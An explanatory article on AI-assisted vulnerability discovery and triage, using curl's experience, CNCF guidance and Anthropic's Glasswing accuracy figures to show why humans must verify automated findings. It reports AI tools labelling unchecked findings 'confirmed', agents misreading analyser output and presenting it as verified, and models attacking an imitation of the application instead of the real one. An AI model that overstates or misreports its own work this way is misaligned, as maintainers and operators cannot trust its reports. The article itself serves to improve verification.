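# Human judgement in AI-assisted vulnerability management: what to patch, disclose or leave alone, and how far to trust automated findings

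## What vulnerability management is and what automated discovery has changed

Vulnerability management is the work of finding security flaws in software, deciding which of them matter, repairing them, and getting the repairs onto the machines that run the software. Software makers and the organisations that run the software each do part of this work, and volunteers, independent researchers and government agencies do much of the rest. Finding flaws used to take scarce expertise, but that changed in 2026. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, now warns its maintainers that people with no expertise can find real vulnerabilities with little effort, and can just as easily produce convincing reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. The two kinds of report look much alike when they arrive. Until somebody confirms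 it, each is only a finding, meaning a claim by a tool or a person that a piece of software has a flaw.

### One flaw from start to finish

Framelet is an invented library that decodes image files. Two volunteers maintain it in the evenings. A company builds Framelet into a document-scanning server, which it sells to hospitals, and one hospital runs four of those servers. Every image file starts with a number that gives the picture's width. Framelet sets aside a fixed amount of memory and uses the width to decide how many bytes to copy into it, without checking that they fit. If a file gives a false width that is too large, Framelet overwrites the adjacent memory. With some care, an attacker can use this to run their own commands on the server, which security people call remote code execution.

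A researcher runs an AI tool on Framelet's code and gets a finding that identifies the faulty lines. She can read the code and test on her own computer whether a doctored file crashes it. She doesn't know who uses Framelet, whether somebody has already reported the flaw privately, or whether the volunteers intended the library to accept files from strangers. She then does triage by reproducing the crash, searching for earlier reports, discarding the tool's weaker findings and rating the rest.

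Then she writes privately to the two volunteers, with an explanation, the doctored file and perhaps a suggested repair. They triage the finding again, as they should, because they know which behaviour users are meant to rely on and which odd-looking code is deliberate. But they have no list of users, because anyone can copy an open-source library without telling its authors. They can't tell whether the flaw is in a few hobby projects or in half of a country's hospitals.

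The repair is one line that rejects any width too large for the memory. The volunteers write it, test it and release a new version of Framelet. The hospital is not protected yet. The company must first notice the new version, put it into its server software, test the result and ship its own update. It knows which of its products contain Framelet if it has kept an inventory, but it doesn't know how each hospital has set up its network.

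A public advisory comes out at about the same time, describing the flaw and listing the repaired versions. The hospital needs the advisory, but attackers read it too, and they can compare the old code with the new to work out what the added line prevents. If the volunteers publish before the company has its update ready, the hospital has a well-documented flaw and no update to install until the company releases one.

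The operator, here the hospital's IT staff, installs the fix. They know which servers face the internet, what else depends on them, and when the wards can do without scanning for an hour. They usually can't judge the flaw and rely on the vendor's description. Copying the new files isn't always enough. PHP's developers released urgent fixes for the language, which many web servers run, in October 2026, and Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reminded administrators to restart their servers afterwards, because the old code otherwise stays in memory.

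A public agency can see attacks across many organisations at once, which none of these people can. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue, the KEV, of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026) reports that CISA added a Windows flaw to the catalogue that month and gave federal agencies until the 16th to act, three days after Microsoft released the fix. But CISA doesn't know which of the hospital's four servers matters most, or what an hour of downtime would cost.

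Real cases often break this order. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before PHP published the flaws or the fixes. A company that runs its software as an online service can fix a flaw on its own machines without customers installing anything, and often does so without public notice.

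### Bugs, vulnerabilities and attacks

A bug is any error in a program, such as Framelet drawing some pictures slightly too green. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's security rules should prevent. Whether an error is a vulnerability therefore depends on the rules as well as the code. Developers write those rules down in a threat model, which states which attackers the software must withstand and which inputs it trusts. CNCF gives the example of a program that only the all-powerful "root" user can start. A finding that this program lets its user take privileged actions is accurate but useless, because root can already take them.

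Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool used in phones, cars and televisions. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se), he describes an AI-generated report whose findings fell into several of these categories. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team judged one to be a low-severity vulnerability, one to be an ordinary bug, and three to be false positives that described shortcomings curl's documentation already mentions.

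Most real vulnerabilities are never used in a known attack. By Google's count, attackers had used about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. Attempted attacks don't always succeed, either. Hacktron, which sells AI security research and so has no obvious motive to play down the danger, found that attempts to exploit the PHP flaws were widespread but confirmed break-ins were much rarer, because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target.

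Published vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the authority is typically the product's vendor or a security research organisation. Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard, which rates how bad an attack could be but not how likely one is. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical".

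A proof of concept is an input or small program that demonstrates the flaw, like the researcher's doctored image. A patch removes the flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit. In late October, PHP offered a mitigation for another flaw it had not yet repaired. Administrators of affected servers could switch off a feature that tracks the progress of uploads. The hospital could similarly refuse image files from outside.

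In coordinated disclosure, the custom the researcher followed, the finder tells the maintainers first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed period, often 90 days. A zero-day usually means a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix, but Microsoft also uses the term for publicly disclosed flaws that nobody has yet attacked (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*, 2026).

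### How AI tools look for flaws

Programs that look for flaws are decades old, and two older methods remain in daily use. A pattern-matching scanner compares code with a catalogue of risky constructions. Run on Framelet, it might flag the faulty copy operation along with a hundred similar ones that are safe, because it doesn't take into account what each one is for. Fuzzing means feeding a program random or scrambled inputs until something breaks. A fuzzer would run Framelet on millions of damaged image files and might hit on the false width by luck. The crash and the file that caused it would then be solid evidence of a flaw. But a fuzzer tests only the code that its inputs reach, and it does poorly with flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing permission check.

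Current AI tools start from the source code and work more like a human reviewer. CNCF's recipe for maintainers has three steps. The maintainer first asks a commercial model to rank the project's files by how likely they are to contain vulnerabilities. For each file, the maintainer then tells the model that it is in a hacking competition and must find the most serious flaw. Finally, the maintainer has the model write a proof of concept for the best candidates. For Framelet, the model would read the decoding routine and hypothesize that the width comes from the file and that nothing limits its size before the copy. It would test this by running Framelet on an image built with a false width. If the program crashes, the model writes up the cause, the steps to reproduce it and often a proposed patch.

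Tools differ a lot in how thoroughly they test their findings. In the curl scan, the "confirmed" label was based on a second inspection of the source code. Microsoft's MDASH appears to go further. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) describes several models and more than a hundred specialised agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in steps) that find suspicious code, examine it and then establish whether an attacker could actually exploit it.

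Stenberg lists several ways in which AI analysers, which use language models, improve on older tools. They can spot comments that don't match what the code does. They can use knowledge of third-party libraries and of the communication standards curl implements to find code that misuses either. They can review versions of curl for platforms where its developers can't run their ordinary analysers. They also explain flaws well, which the older tools did badly, though the patches they suggest are usually not a complete fix. Stenberg has not yet seen them report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of known kinds.

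Teams can also combine AI with fuzzing. Mozilla's engineers built an AI system on top of their existing fuzzing setup, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) credits the system with 271 bugs found and fixed for a single Firefox release.

The best-known system of late 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic announced a preview in April, said the system could discover vulnerabilities on its own, and gave it first to selected partners under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes patches. In October it added OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), the service sends maintainers the model's reports without human review. OpenAI makes similar claims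 for its GPT-5.5-Cyber model and offers a code-scanning tool, Codex Security. Google's Big Sleep agent found its first previously unknown flaw in real software in late 2024. Smaller firms such as AISLE, Zeropath and Hacktron sell or run their own tools.

Nearly all of this comes from the tools' makers. Stenberg, whose curl project has used several of the tools, saw no evidence that Mythos found more or subtler flaws than its predecessors. curl has already been checked unusually thoroughly, so his experience is weak evidence of how Mythos performs on other software. But he has no doubt that AI analysers as a group are better than every traditional analyser he has used.

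### The rise in published vulnerabilities

The change is clearest in the monthly number of new CVE records. The table's figures up to August come from SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026), and the later ones come from DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Both companies sell security products.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,273 | 4,305 |
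| February | 3,673 | 4,616 |
| March | 4,010 | 6,236 |
| April | 4,033 | 5,814 |
| May | 3,980 | 6,937 |
| June | 3,682 | 7,952 |
| July | 3,774 | 9,761 |
| August | 3,629 | 10,536 |
| September | 4,537 | 15,074 |
| 1–25 October | – | 13,932 |

The monthly count of CVE records was level with the previous year in January and had nearly tripled by August. The last increase is a little smaller than it looks, because DefectDojo's totals imply about 12,700 records for August, some 2,000 more than SOCRadar's. Forecasters did not expect this growth. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) started the year with a median forecast of about 59,000 CVEs and raised it to 66,000 in June. The actual total exceeded that in mid-September, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that it had passed 100,000 by 18 November.

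Some of this increase is certainly not due to AI. Poleg's *Software vulnerabilities published per month* stresses that a CVE count measures reporting, so it goes up when more people look for flaws, when more organisations may issue identifiers, or when they file more readily. Two large cataloguers spent part of 2026 entering old flaws that had never had a record. The climb had also begun by February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. CVE records have no standard field for AI involvement, so nobody can simply count the AI share.

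The big vendors' own figures are harder to dismiss. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported 433 fixes in one Chrome update in July, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433, and Chrome's director of engineering attributed the number to better AI models and the money behind them. Microsoft's monthly batch grew from 163 new CVEs in April to 1,415 in October, by the count that ID.nl cites, and Microsoft also attributes part of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws were presumably there already, so the increases don't mean that the software got worse, and it is better for vendors to find the flaws before attackers do.

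### Where the shortage has moved

Discovery has sped up far more than the other stages, so a faster tool only lengthens the queue of findings to check. Suppose Framelet's volunteers can spare six hours a week and need three hours to check a finding, which lets them check two a week. If the researcher's tool produces forty findings overnight, they have twenty weeks of checking to do before they repair anything, and a real vulnerability at the end of the queue has to wait while they check the false ones ahead of it.

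The three hours are invented, but CNCF's own estimate is higher, at hours to days per report. CNCF divides the work into scanning, triage, fixing and installation, and expects the bottleneck to move from one stage to the next. Many projects are stuck at triage. Kubernetes, a large and well-organised project for running software across many servers, has begun to get stuck at fixing as well. Anthropic had a similar problem as a finder of vulnerabilities. By October it had more than 29,000 candidates and had found time to review only about 6,000 by hand. Its response, OSS Scanner, gets findings out faster by leaving the checking to maintainers, which is why Anthropic recommends it only to teams with time to spare. Public bodies are short of staff too. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database add details to CVE records, but the database no longer routinely does this for every record,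 as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in April.

The effect on operators is less clear. In June, FIRST told maintainers to expect roughly double the work but teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load, since their work grows more with the number of products they run than with the number of flaws. This is plausible, because one update can carry a thousand fixes. But FIRST was assuming 66,000 CVEs, and even a single update needs testing. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) relays warnings that the huge batches are straining corporate teams, who often have to test individual updates before deploying them.

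AI can help at these later stages too, and CNCF encourages maintainers to use it for sorting reports and drafting repairs. It also tells them that whoever submits the code answers for it. For any finding, then, somebody still has to settle five things:

1. Is it real? The volunteers have to establish that a false width does what the researcher's tool claims, and that it breaks a rule Framelet was supposed to keep.
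2. How urgent is it? The same flaw can be an emergency on a server that faces the internet and a minor matter on one that only three clerks can reach.
3. Should anyone fix it at all? A repair costs time and can break things, and sometimes blocking the dangerous input, or retiring the old server, is the better use of a week.
4. Which fix? The tool's patch, the maintainers' own version and a temporary mitigation carry different risks, and the hospital has to decide how much testing it wants before it trusts any of them.
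5. Whom to tell, and when? The maintainers need to know before the public does, and the hospital needs to know before attackers can make use of the news.

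## Checking whether a reported flaw is real

Framelet's two volunteers receive the researcher's message. In it, the researcher names a file and a line, explains in confident English how an attacker could take over a server, and suggests a fix. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, observe that maintainers used to take a clear, well-organised report as a sign of careful research, but that anyone can now generate one, so the volunteers have to check the claim itself.

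| Check | What it rules out | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code behave as described? | Invented or misread code | Reading the code, or running it |
| Can an attacker's input reach it? | Sloppy code that only trusted data reaches | A working attack proves a yes; a no takes knowledge of how people use the software |
| Is the behaviour documented, or outside the project's security boundary? | Intended behaviour and ordinary bugs | Knowledge of the software's purpose |
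| Does the proof of concept work on a clean build? | Theoretical flaws and rigged demonstrations | A machine |
| Is it already known or fixed? | Duplicates and old flaws | A machine for public records and past fixes, the maintainers for private reports |
| What is the root cause? | Wrong explanations, and repairs that miss the flaw | A person, with help from tests |

The order can change. A search for duplicates takes minutes, so it makes sense to do it early, and a good proof of concept can let a reviewer answer the first two questions at once.

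### Reading the code and tracing the input

The volunteers open the file that the researcher named. In the worst case, the function isn't there. If it is, the tool may still have missed something, such as a line elsewhere that already rejects large widths. Ding and colleagues cite one experiment in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code, apparently because the prompt suggested there were some. In another, the model's verdict changed when researchers renamed variables, even though the program worked as before. Both experiments predate the current models, but a second reading by a similar model still isn't independent confirmation.

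The volunteers next check whether an attacker can control the input. Suppose Framelet also has a routine that loads colour tables and copies data without checking its length. A tool would have good reason to flag it, but the routine only reads a file that comes with Framelet, and an attacker who can replace that file already controls the machine. To tell this case from the dangerous one, the volunteers trace the length back from the copy, function by function, until they find whether it comes from something a stranger controls. In the image decoder, the length comes from the image file, which a stranger can supply.

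Automated tools are good at tracing how data moves through code but less good at identifying which inputs are dangerous, because that depends on facts such as who sends files to a hospital's server. If a tool finds no path from a dangerous input to the reported flaw, that is only weak evidence that none exists, since large programs have a great many paths.

### What the project promised

A project's security boundary is the line between what it undertakes to protect against and what it leaves to others. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes its boundary in unusual detail, with a long list of problems that the team doesn't count as vulnerabilities. The team guarantees nothing if an application calls curl in a way that the documentation warns against. Talking someone into running a malicious curl command doesn't count, because the attacker could have talked them into running something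 worse. Line breaks in a username can confuse the server, but the team excludes this problem because curl deliberately lets users send odd data. Flaws in curl's test programs don't count either, since nobody is supposed to use those programs in production.

If a malicious server can only make curl crash, the curl team will probably call that a bug rather than a vulnerability. Such a server can already stall a transfer or send a huge amount of data, and the team expects applications to survive an ordinary crash. So a tool could find a repeatable crash in curl that isn't a vulnerability. The same crash in the hospital's document-scanning server might stop every ward from scanning, and the company that sells the server would be right to treat it as a vulnerability. Testing the code can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference is in what each maker promised its users.

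Experts also find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next curl release, then withdrawing it as "just a bug".

Letting maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability is risky, because an overworked team has a strong incentive to decide in its own favour. curl has two partial safeguards. Its policy allows for arguments about what the documentation means, and the team may accept the report after all. The project also publishes every vulnerability report it has handled, valid or not, so outsiders can see what it rejected and why.

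### Running the proof

A clean build is a fresh copy of the released code, compiled with ordinary settings on a machine the reporter has never touched. The volunteers build Framelet this way and open the doctored image. They should use an isolated machine, since the image comes from a stranger. They should also open a normal image to check that the crash comes from the false width and not from a fault in the build.

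Many proofs fail here. CNCF has received some that don't compile and others that are only unit tests, which call one function on its own. Such a test might crash Framelet's copying routine by passing it a huge width, even if Framelet would reject every file with that width before the routine ran. Models also tend to write code that resembles the application and attack that instead, because it's easier. CNCF takes this as a hint that the real application is safe, but the hint is weak because a model may attack the imitation even when an attack on the real application would have worked.

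A reported attack still needs to be run, even if the report includes a log of it succeeding. Ding and colleagues describe AI agents that run a compiler or analyser with the wrong settings, misread the output and present the result as verified.

A complete proof saves everyone time because the volunteers can watch the crash happen instead of arguing about whether it could. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the flaw may be real but need a particular processor, an optional feature or unlucky timing. The volunteers should therefore ask the researcher for her exact set-up before they close the report.

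Some flaws never cause a crash. If a proof of concept shows that one clerk can open another clerk's scans, a machine can confirm that the file opens, but whoever designed the permissions has to say whether the clerk was meant to have access.

### Old flaws and deeper causes

Two researchers with similar tools will often find the same flaw, and only the maintainers can see other people's private reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, mentions that curl now gets very detailed duplicate reports.

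Ding and colleagues warn that developers often fix security flaws without announcing them, and that a model that has read the old code changes can then present such a flaw as a new discovery. A search of CVE records won't reveal the mistake if nobody filed one for the flaw. Running the proof on the newest version usually will, since a fixed flaw no longer reproduces. If the proof works on last year's version of Framelet but fails on this year's, the flaw was real and the hospital may still have it, but the volunteers have nothing left to fix.

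The last thing to check is the root cause. A crash shows where the program broke, but the mistake can be somewhere else. Suppose three image formats in Framelet share the code that reads the width. Adding a check to one format's copying routine would stop the researcher's file but leave the flaw reachable through the other two formats. The volunteers also need to know when the mistake entered the code, because that determines which versions the advisory should list.

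Stenberg, who knew curl's code best, looks up when each confirmed vulnerability was introduced, and he still got one badly wrong. In December 2024 he announced that CVE-2024-11053 had been in curl for 9,039 days, almost 25 years, which would have been a record. Intensive bisecting then showed that a much later change had introduced it. Bisecting means testing a version halfway between one that has the flaw and one that doesn't, then repeating this on the remaining range, so searching a thousand versions takes about ten tests. A machine can do this unaided if it has a reliable proof of concept.

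### AI scans of curl

Stenberg's post of 11 May 2026 on daniel.haxx.se describes the best-documented case of a maintainer checking a leading model's output. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract and waited weeks but never got access, so someone who had it ran the scan for him. The report arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code.

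Only one of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities was accepted by the security team after review, and it was of low severity. The team rejected three because the reported behaviour broke none of the project's promises, and judged the other to be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. Stenberg calls only those three false positives, but the count is four if the term covers every finding that turns out not to be a vulnerability.

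The report also listed bugs that the model had classed as having no effect on security. Stenberg counts about twenty bugs in all, and says they were well explained, with barely any false positives. The report's claims about ordinary bugs therefore held up better than its claims about vulnerabilities. The model could evidently read C code, and its mistakes were mostly about what curl is supposed to guarantee its users.

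People interpreted the short list differently. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, while SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* relays the view that the result shows how robust curl is. Both could be right, but neither justifies the word "confirmed". A week-long review by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, done in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI, had a similar yield. It produced 22 issues, and in his weekly email of 12 June Stenberg mentioned one that the team was treating as a vulnerability.

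Two other AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had produced a much longer list for curl the year before. The team finished checking the list's 809 potential issues in October 2025, and about 15% were real problems, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October. That share isn't comparable with the Mythos result, because it counts ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

In his May post, Stenberg credits AI tools, mainly these two and OpenAI's Codex Security, with two to three hundred bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of their findings became published vulnerabilities, so most of the real defects were ordinary bugs. This is tolerable for curl, which fixes all known bugs anyway. But when an ordinary bug is reported as a vulnerability instead of being filed in the bug tracker, the security team has to spend time on it.

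Ding and colleagues warn that a suggested patch may compile, pass its test and still introduce a new weakness. Suppose another part of Framelet has 1,000 bytes of memory and has filled 200. It subtracts to find that 800 remain, then rejects any width larger than that. A tool flags the subtraction as risky and proposes adding the width to 200 and comparing the sum with 1,000. The two tests are the same in ordinary arithmetic, but if the program stores numbers in 32 bits, it starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295. A false width of 4,294,967,200 plus 200 then comes out as 104, which is below 1,000, so Framelet starts copying four billion bytes. A quick test with a width of 70,000 wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions reject it. A reviewer has to understand why the original line used subtraction.

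Tired maintainers will be tempted to accept such changes just to get rid of a report. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recounts a mild example from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. A proposed change replaced a function for joining text, partly because that function attracts automated warnings and CVE reports. Eli Schwartz, who raised the case on a security mailing list, thought the change was meant to reduce the reporting pressure and doubted that the maintainers believed it made OpenSC much safer. The replacement probably did no harm, but making a habit of such changes means altering security code without finding out whether anything was wrong with it.

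### How curl ended its bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people who report vulnerabilities. curl's last one started in April 2019 and paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw and almost $5,000 for a high-severity one. In the first five and a half years, the project received 477 reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, or 15.4% by Stenberg's count.

Then language models made it easy to write a report without finding a flaw. Maintainers call these reports AI slop. By mid-2025 about 20% of curl's reports were slop and only about 5% were valid, according to Ding and colleagues. When 15.4% of reports were valid, the team had to check six or seven to find one vulnerability, and at 5% it had to check twenty. Slop can't explain the whole decline, though. If the team had deleted every slop report unread, the valid share would have risen only to about 6%. Stenberg attributes the decline to slop, human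 reporters who were doing worse than ever, and people who seemed keener to find fault with curl than to help.

In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of curl's bounty, and it closed on 1 February. He wanted to remove the incentive for made-up reports. curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub's private reporting feature, and promised to keep banning and publicly ridiculing anyone who sent slop. The number of reports fell, but Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that slop had already turned up in the new inbox.

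curl took vulnerability reports through GitHub for less than a month. On 25 February Stenberg announced that the project would return to HackerOne, still without rewards. According to SRLabs's summary of his reasons, curl needed to keep private details out of notification emails, track and ban bad reporters, and publish invalid reports clearly marked as invalid. A team with hundreds of reports can't do without these administrative features.

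The reports improved from March. In *High-Quality Chaos*, published on 22 April, Stenberg writes that slop is no longer a problem and that the share of reports that are confirmed is back to 15 or 16%. More of the rejected reports also describe a real bug. Almost every reporter now uses AI, so AI tools were behind the improvement as well as the earlier problem.

The evidence points to a change in tooling, rather than the end of the bounty, as the cause. Slop kept arriving after the payments stopped, and maintainers of about thirty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. When a reader asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Closing the bounty may still have deterred some people who were reporting only for the money, but it came too close to the change in tooling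 for anyone to separate their effects.

The curl team's workload has not fallen as reports have improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the team received more than one report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate. With a steady 15% of reports proving correct, the team still gets five or six wong reports for every right one, and the wrong ones are now long, detailed and plausible. In one April week it received seven reports and confirmed one. In an email about that week, Stenberg adds that several recent reports had found unclear documentation rather than flaws, and the team can at least rewrite the documentation.

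### What to demand of a report, and what to close unread

A project can refuse to do work that the reporter should have done. CNCF wants reporters to compare each finding with the project's threat model, build a proof of concept that attacks the real program, and have a person review everything before sending it. It treats reports without a proof of concept as low priority. If an AI model refuses to write the exploit, the reporter has to write it.

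SRLabs, which audits code professionally, is a little more lenient and accepts a minimal example that triggers the flaw, a failing test, or a reasoned account of how untrusted input reaches a sensitive action. The two standards conflict over tests because CNCF rejects proofs that are only unit tests. A test that sends a crafted file through Framelet's normal entry point should satisfy both. It is probably sensible for two volunteers to accept any of SRLabs' three kinds of evidence and to look first at reports that include a working attack.

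curl also regulates the prose. Its policy tells people to write briefly in their own "human voice" and not to paste in massive AI-generated explanations. It takes no vulnerability reports by email, because the team loses track of them. It asks reporters to put suspected flaws of low or medium severity straight into the public bug tracker, where anyone can help check them. Sending a report there doesn't mean that the team accepts it as a vulnerability, since it may still prove to be a plain bug.

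A project can close a report that no person has read if a machine can establish the reason for closing it. Fair reasons include a proof of concept that doesn't compile and a duplicate report from the same sender. An automatic reply should give the reason and let the sender try again, because the proof of concept may have failed only because a file was missing. Under its policy, curl also closes reports of minor flaws that affect only releases more than three years old. A machine can check the age of the releases, but a person still has to judge whether the flaw is minor.

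CNCF suggests a quick first pass in which a language model is given the threat model and the report and must name the part of the threat model, if any, that the flaw would break. This is a good way to sort a queue, but a machine should not close a report on the grounds that the flaw isn't a vulnerability. That same judgement went wrong in the Mythos scan, where too many things were called vulnerabilities. A model that erred in the other direction would discard a real vulnerability without anyone noticing. CNCF also points out that maintainers should consider which AI company they trust with unpublished flaws.

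curl went further and accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. The team announced the pause on its HackerOne page and kept supporting its paying customers. The rules for CVE numbering authorities, of which curl is one, require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but Stenberg judged the risk to be minimal. One report came to his private address anyway, and he ignored it. The maintainers came back rested and nothing forced them to break off the pause. Stenberg admitted that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it, though he would be surprised. The next release fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl and the one after that, in October, fixed 22, including the first of high severity since 2023. Nobody has said how many of those were waiting in a reporter's drafts folder in July.

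## How accurate automated findings are

Anthropic (2026) reported on its disclosure dashboard in November that 94.2% of the findings people had reviewed were true positives. The same month, curl's maintainers reviewed 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's OSS Scanner had reported in their code and accepted five (11%). Both figures can be right, because different people judged different findings and used different standards for what counts as real.

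Four questions help with any figure of this kind:

1. Who judged the findings? The tool's maker, a firm it hired, the maintainers and another AI model can all give different answers.
2. Which findings did they judge? If the reviewers started with the most convincing ones, the rest are probably worse.
3. What counted as real? It might be any bug, or only a vulnerability that nobody had reported before.
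4. What did the tool miss? A tool that reports one obvious flaw and overlooks ninety-nine others has perfect precision.

In the curl case, the accuracy rate depends almost entirely on whether any bug counts as a real finding or only a vulnerability does. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an email containing 45 claims, one rated medium and the rest low. The maintainers judged five to be low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 to be "just bugs" and three not to be bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and Stenberg says its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real flaw in the code, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the same reports would probably have scored somewhat better a year earlier.

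### Project Glasswing's figures

The best-known accuracy figures come from *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May update on its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview.

| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 23,019 | – |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of candidates |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
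| Judged valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of the 1,752 |
| Judged valid and also high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of the 1,752 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessments, and Anthropic did a few. The firms tried to reproduce each finding and then gave it a new severity rating. This is much better than having the model assess its own findings, but Anthropic hired the firms, and the firms don't decide what a project promises its users.

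Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. That estimate assumes the 4,450 unassessed findings contain about the same share of high or critical vulnerabilities as the 1,752 assessed ones, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which to assess first. The 90.6% also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low. The total of 23,019 is a count of candidates, not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before triage.

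The update also reports that Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The partners judged their own findings. Cloudflare, for example, counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-positive rate lower than that of human testers. The update gives no figure for either rate.

By 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. People had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid, which gives the 94.2%. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it. If a firm made Framelet's colour-table routine crash, the finding could therefore count as a true positive, even though the routine never receives data from strangers and the volunteers would reject the report.

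Anthropic uses this rule because it hears from the firms long before it hears from the maintainers. It had sent maintainers only 1,862 findings after review, so they had not yet seen most of the 6,009. Anthropic calls the true-positive rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear. Maintainers had patched 629 findings.

Anthropic had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings directly, without outside review, often at the maintainers' request. These made up 63% of all the findings it had sent them, so the 94.2% figure doesn't cover most of the reports maintainers had received from Anthropic.

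### VulnCheck's cross-check

VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use. Its researcher Patrick Garrity has compared Anthropic's totals with Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed and 245 withdrawn findings in the ledger in September, and questioned the true-positive rate, then 91.4%.

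Neither the number of fixes nor the number of withdrawals measures accuracy very well. The number of fixes depends on how much time maintainers have. An entry may be withdrawn because the finding was a mistake or the issue was already known, but Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and the finding gets a new entry. The total of 245 withdrawals therefore doesn't show how many findings were wrong.

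Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, and that assumes Claude also gave such a rating to every finding they did. By contrast, in May the outside firms upheld 69% of the model's high ratings among the findings they judged valid. Garrity doesn't say how many findings had both ratings, and maintainers have their own reasons to play down a flaw. Garrity had already complained in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that Anthropic doesn't publish the inputs to its ratings, so outsiders can't tell why they are so high.

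Anthropic corrected some of its totals downwards on 2 November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. It stopped counting these, along with some withdrawn findings. This lowered the totals for findings reported to maintainers, reported without review and acknowledged by maintainers. It didn't lower the true-positive rate, which by definition includes duplicates.

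A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that duplicates in the ledger had risen from two to more than 1,600. The ledger's "duplicate" label means that Anthropic listed the same bug twice, so the increase is mostly evidence of poor bookkeeping. Garrity instead took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. That does happen, and in September he had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them.

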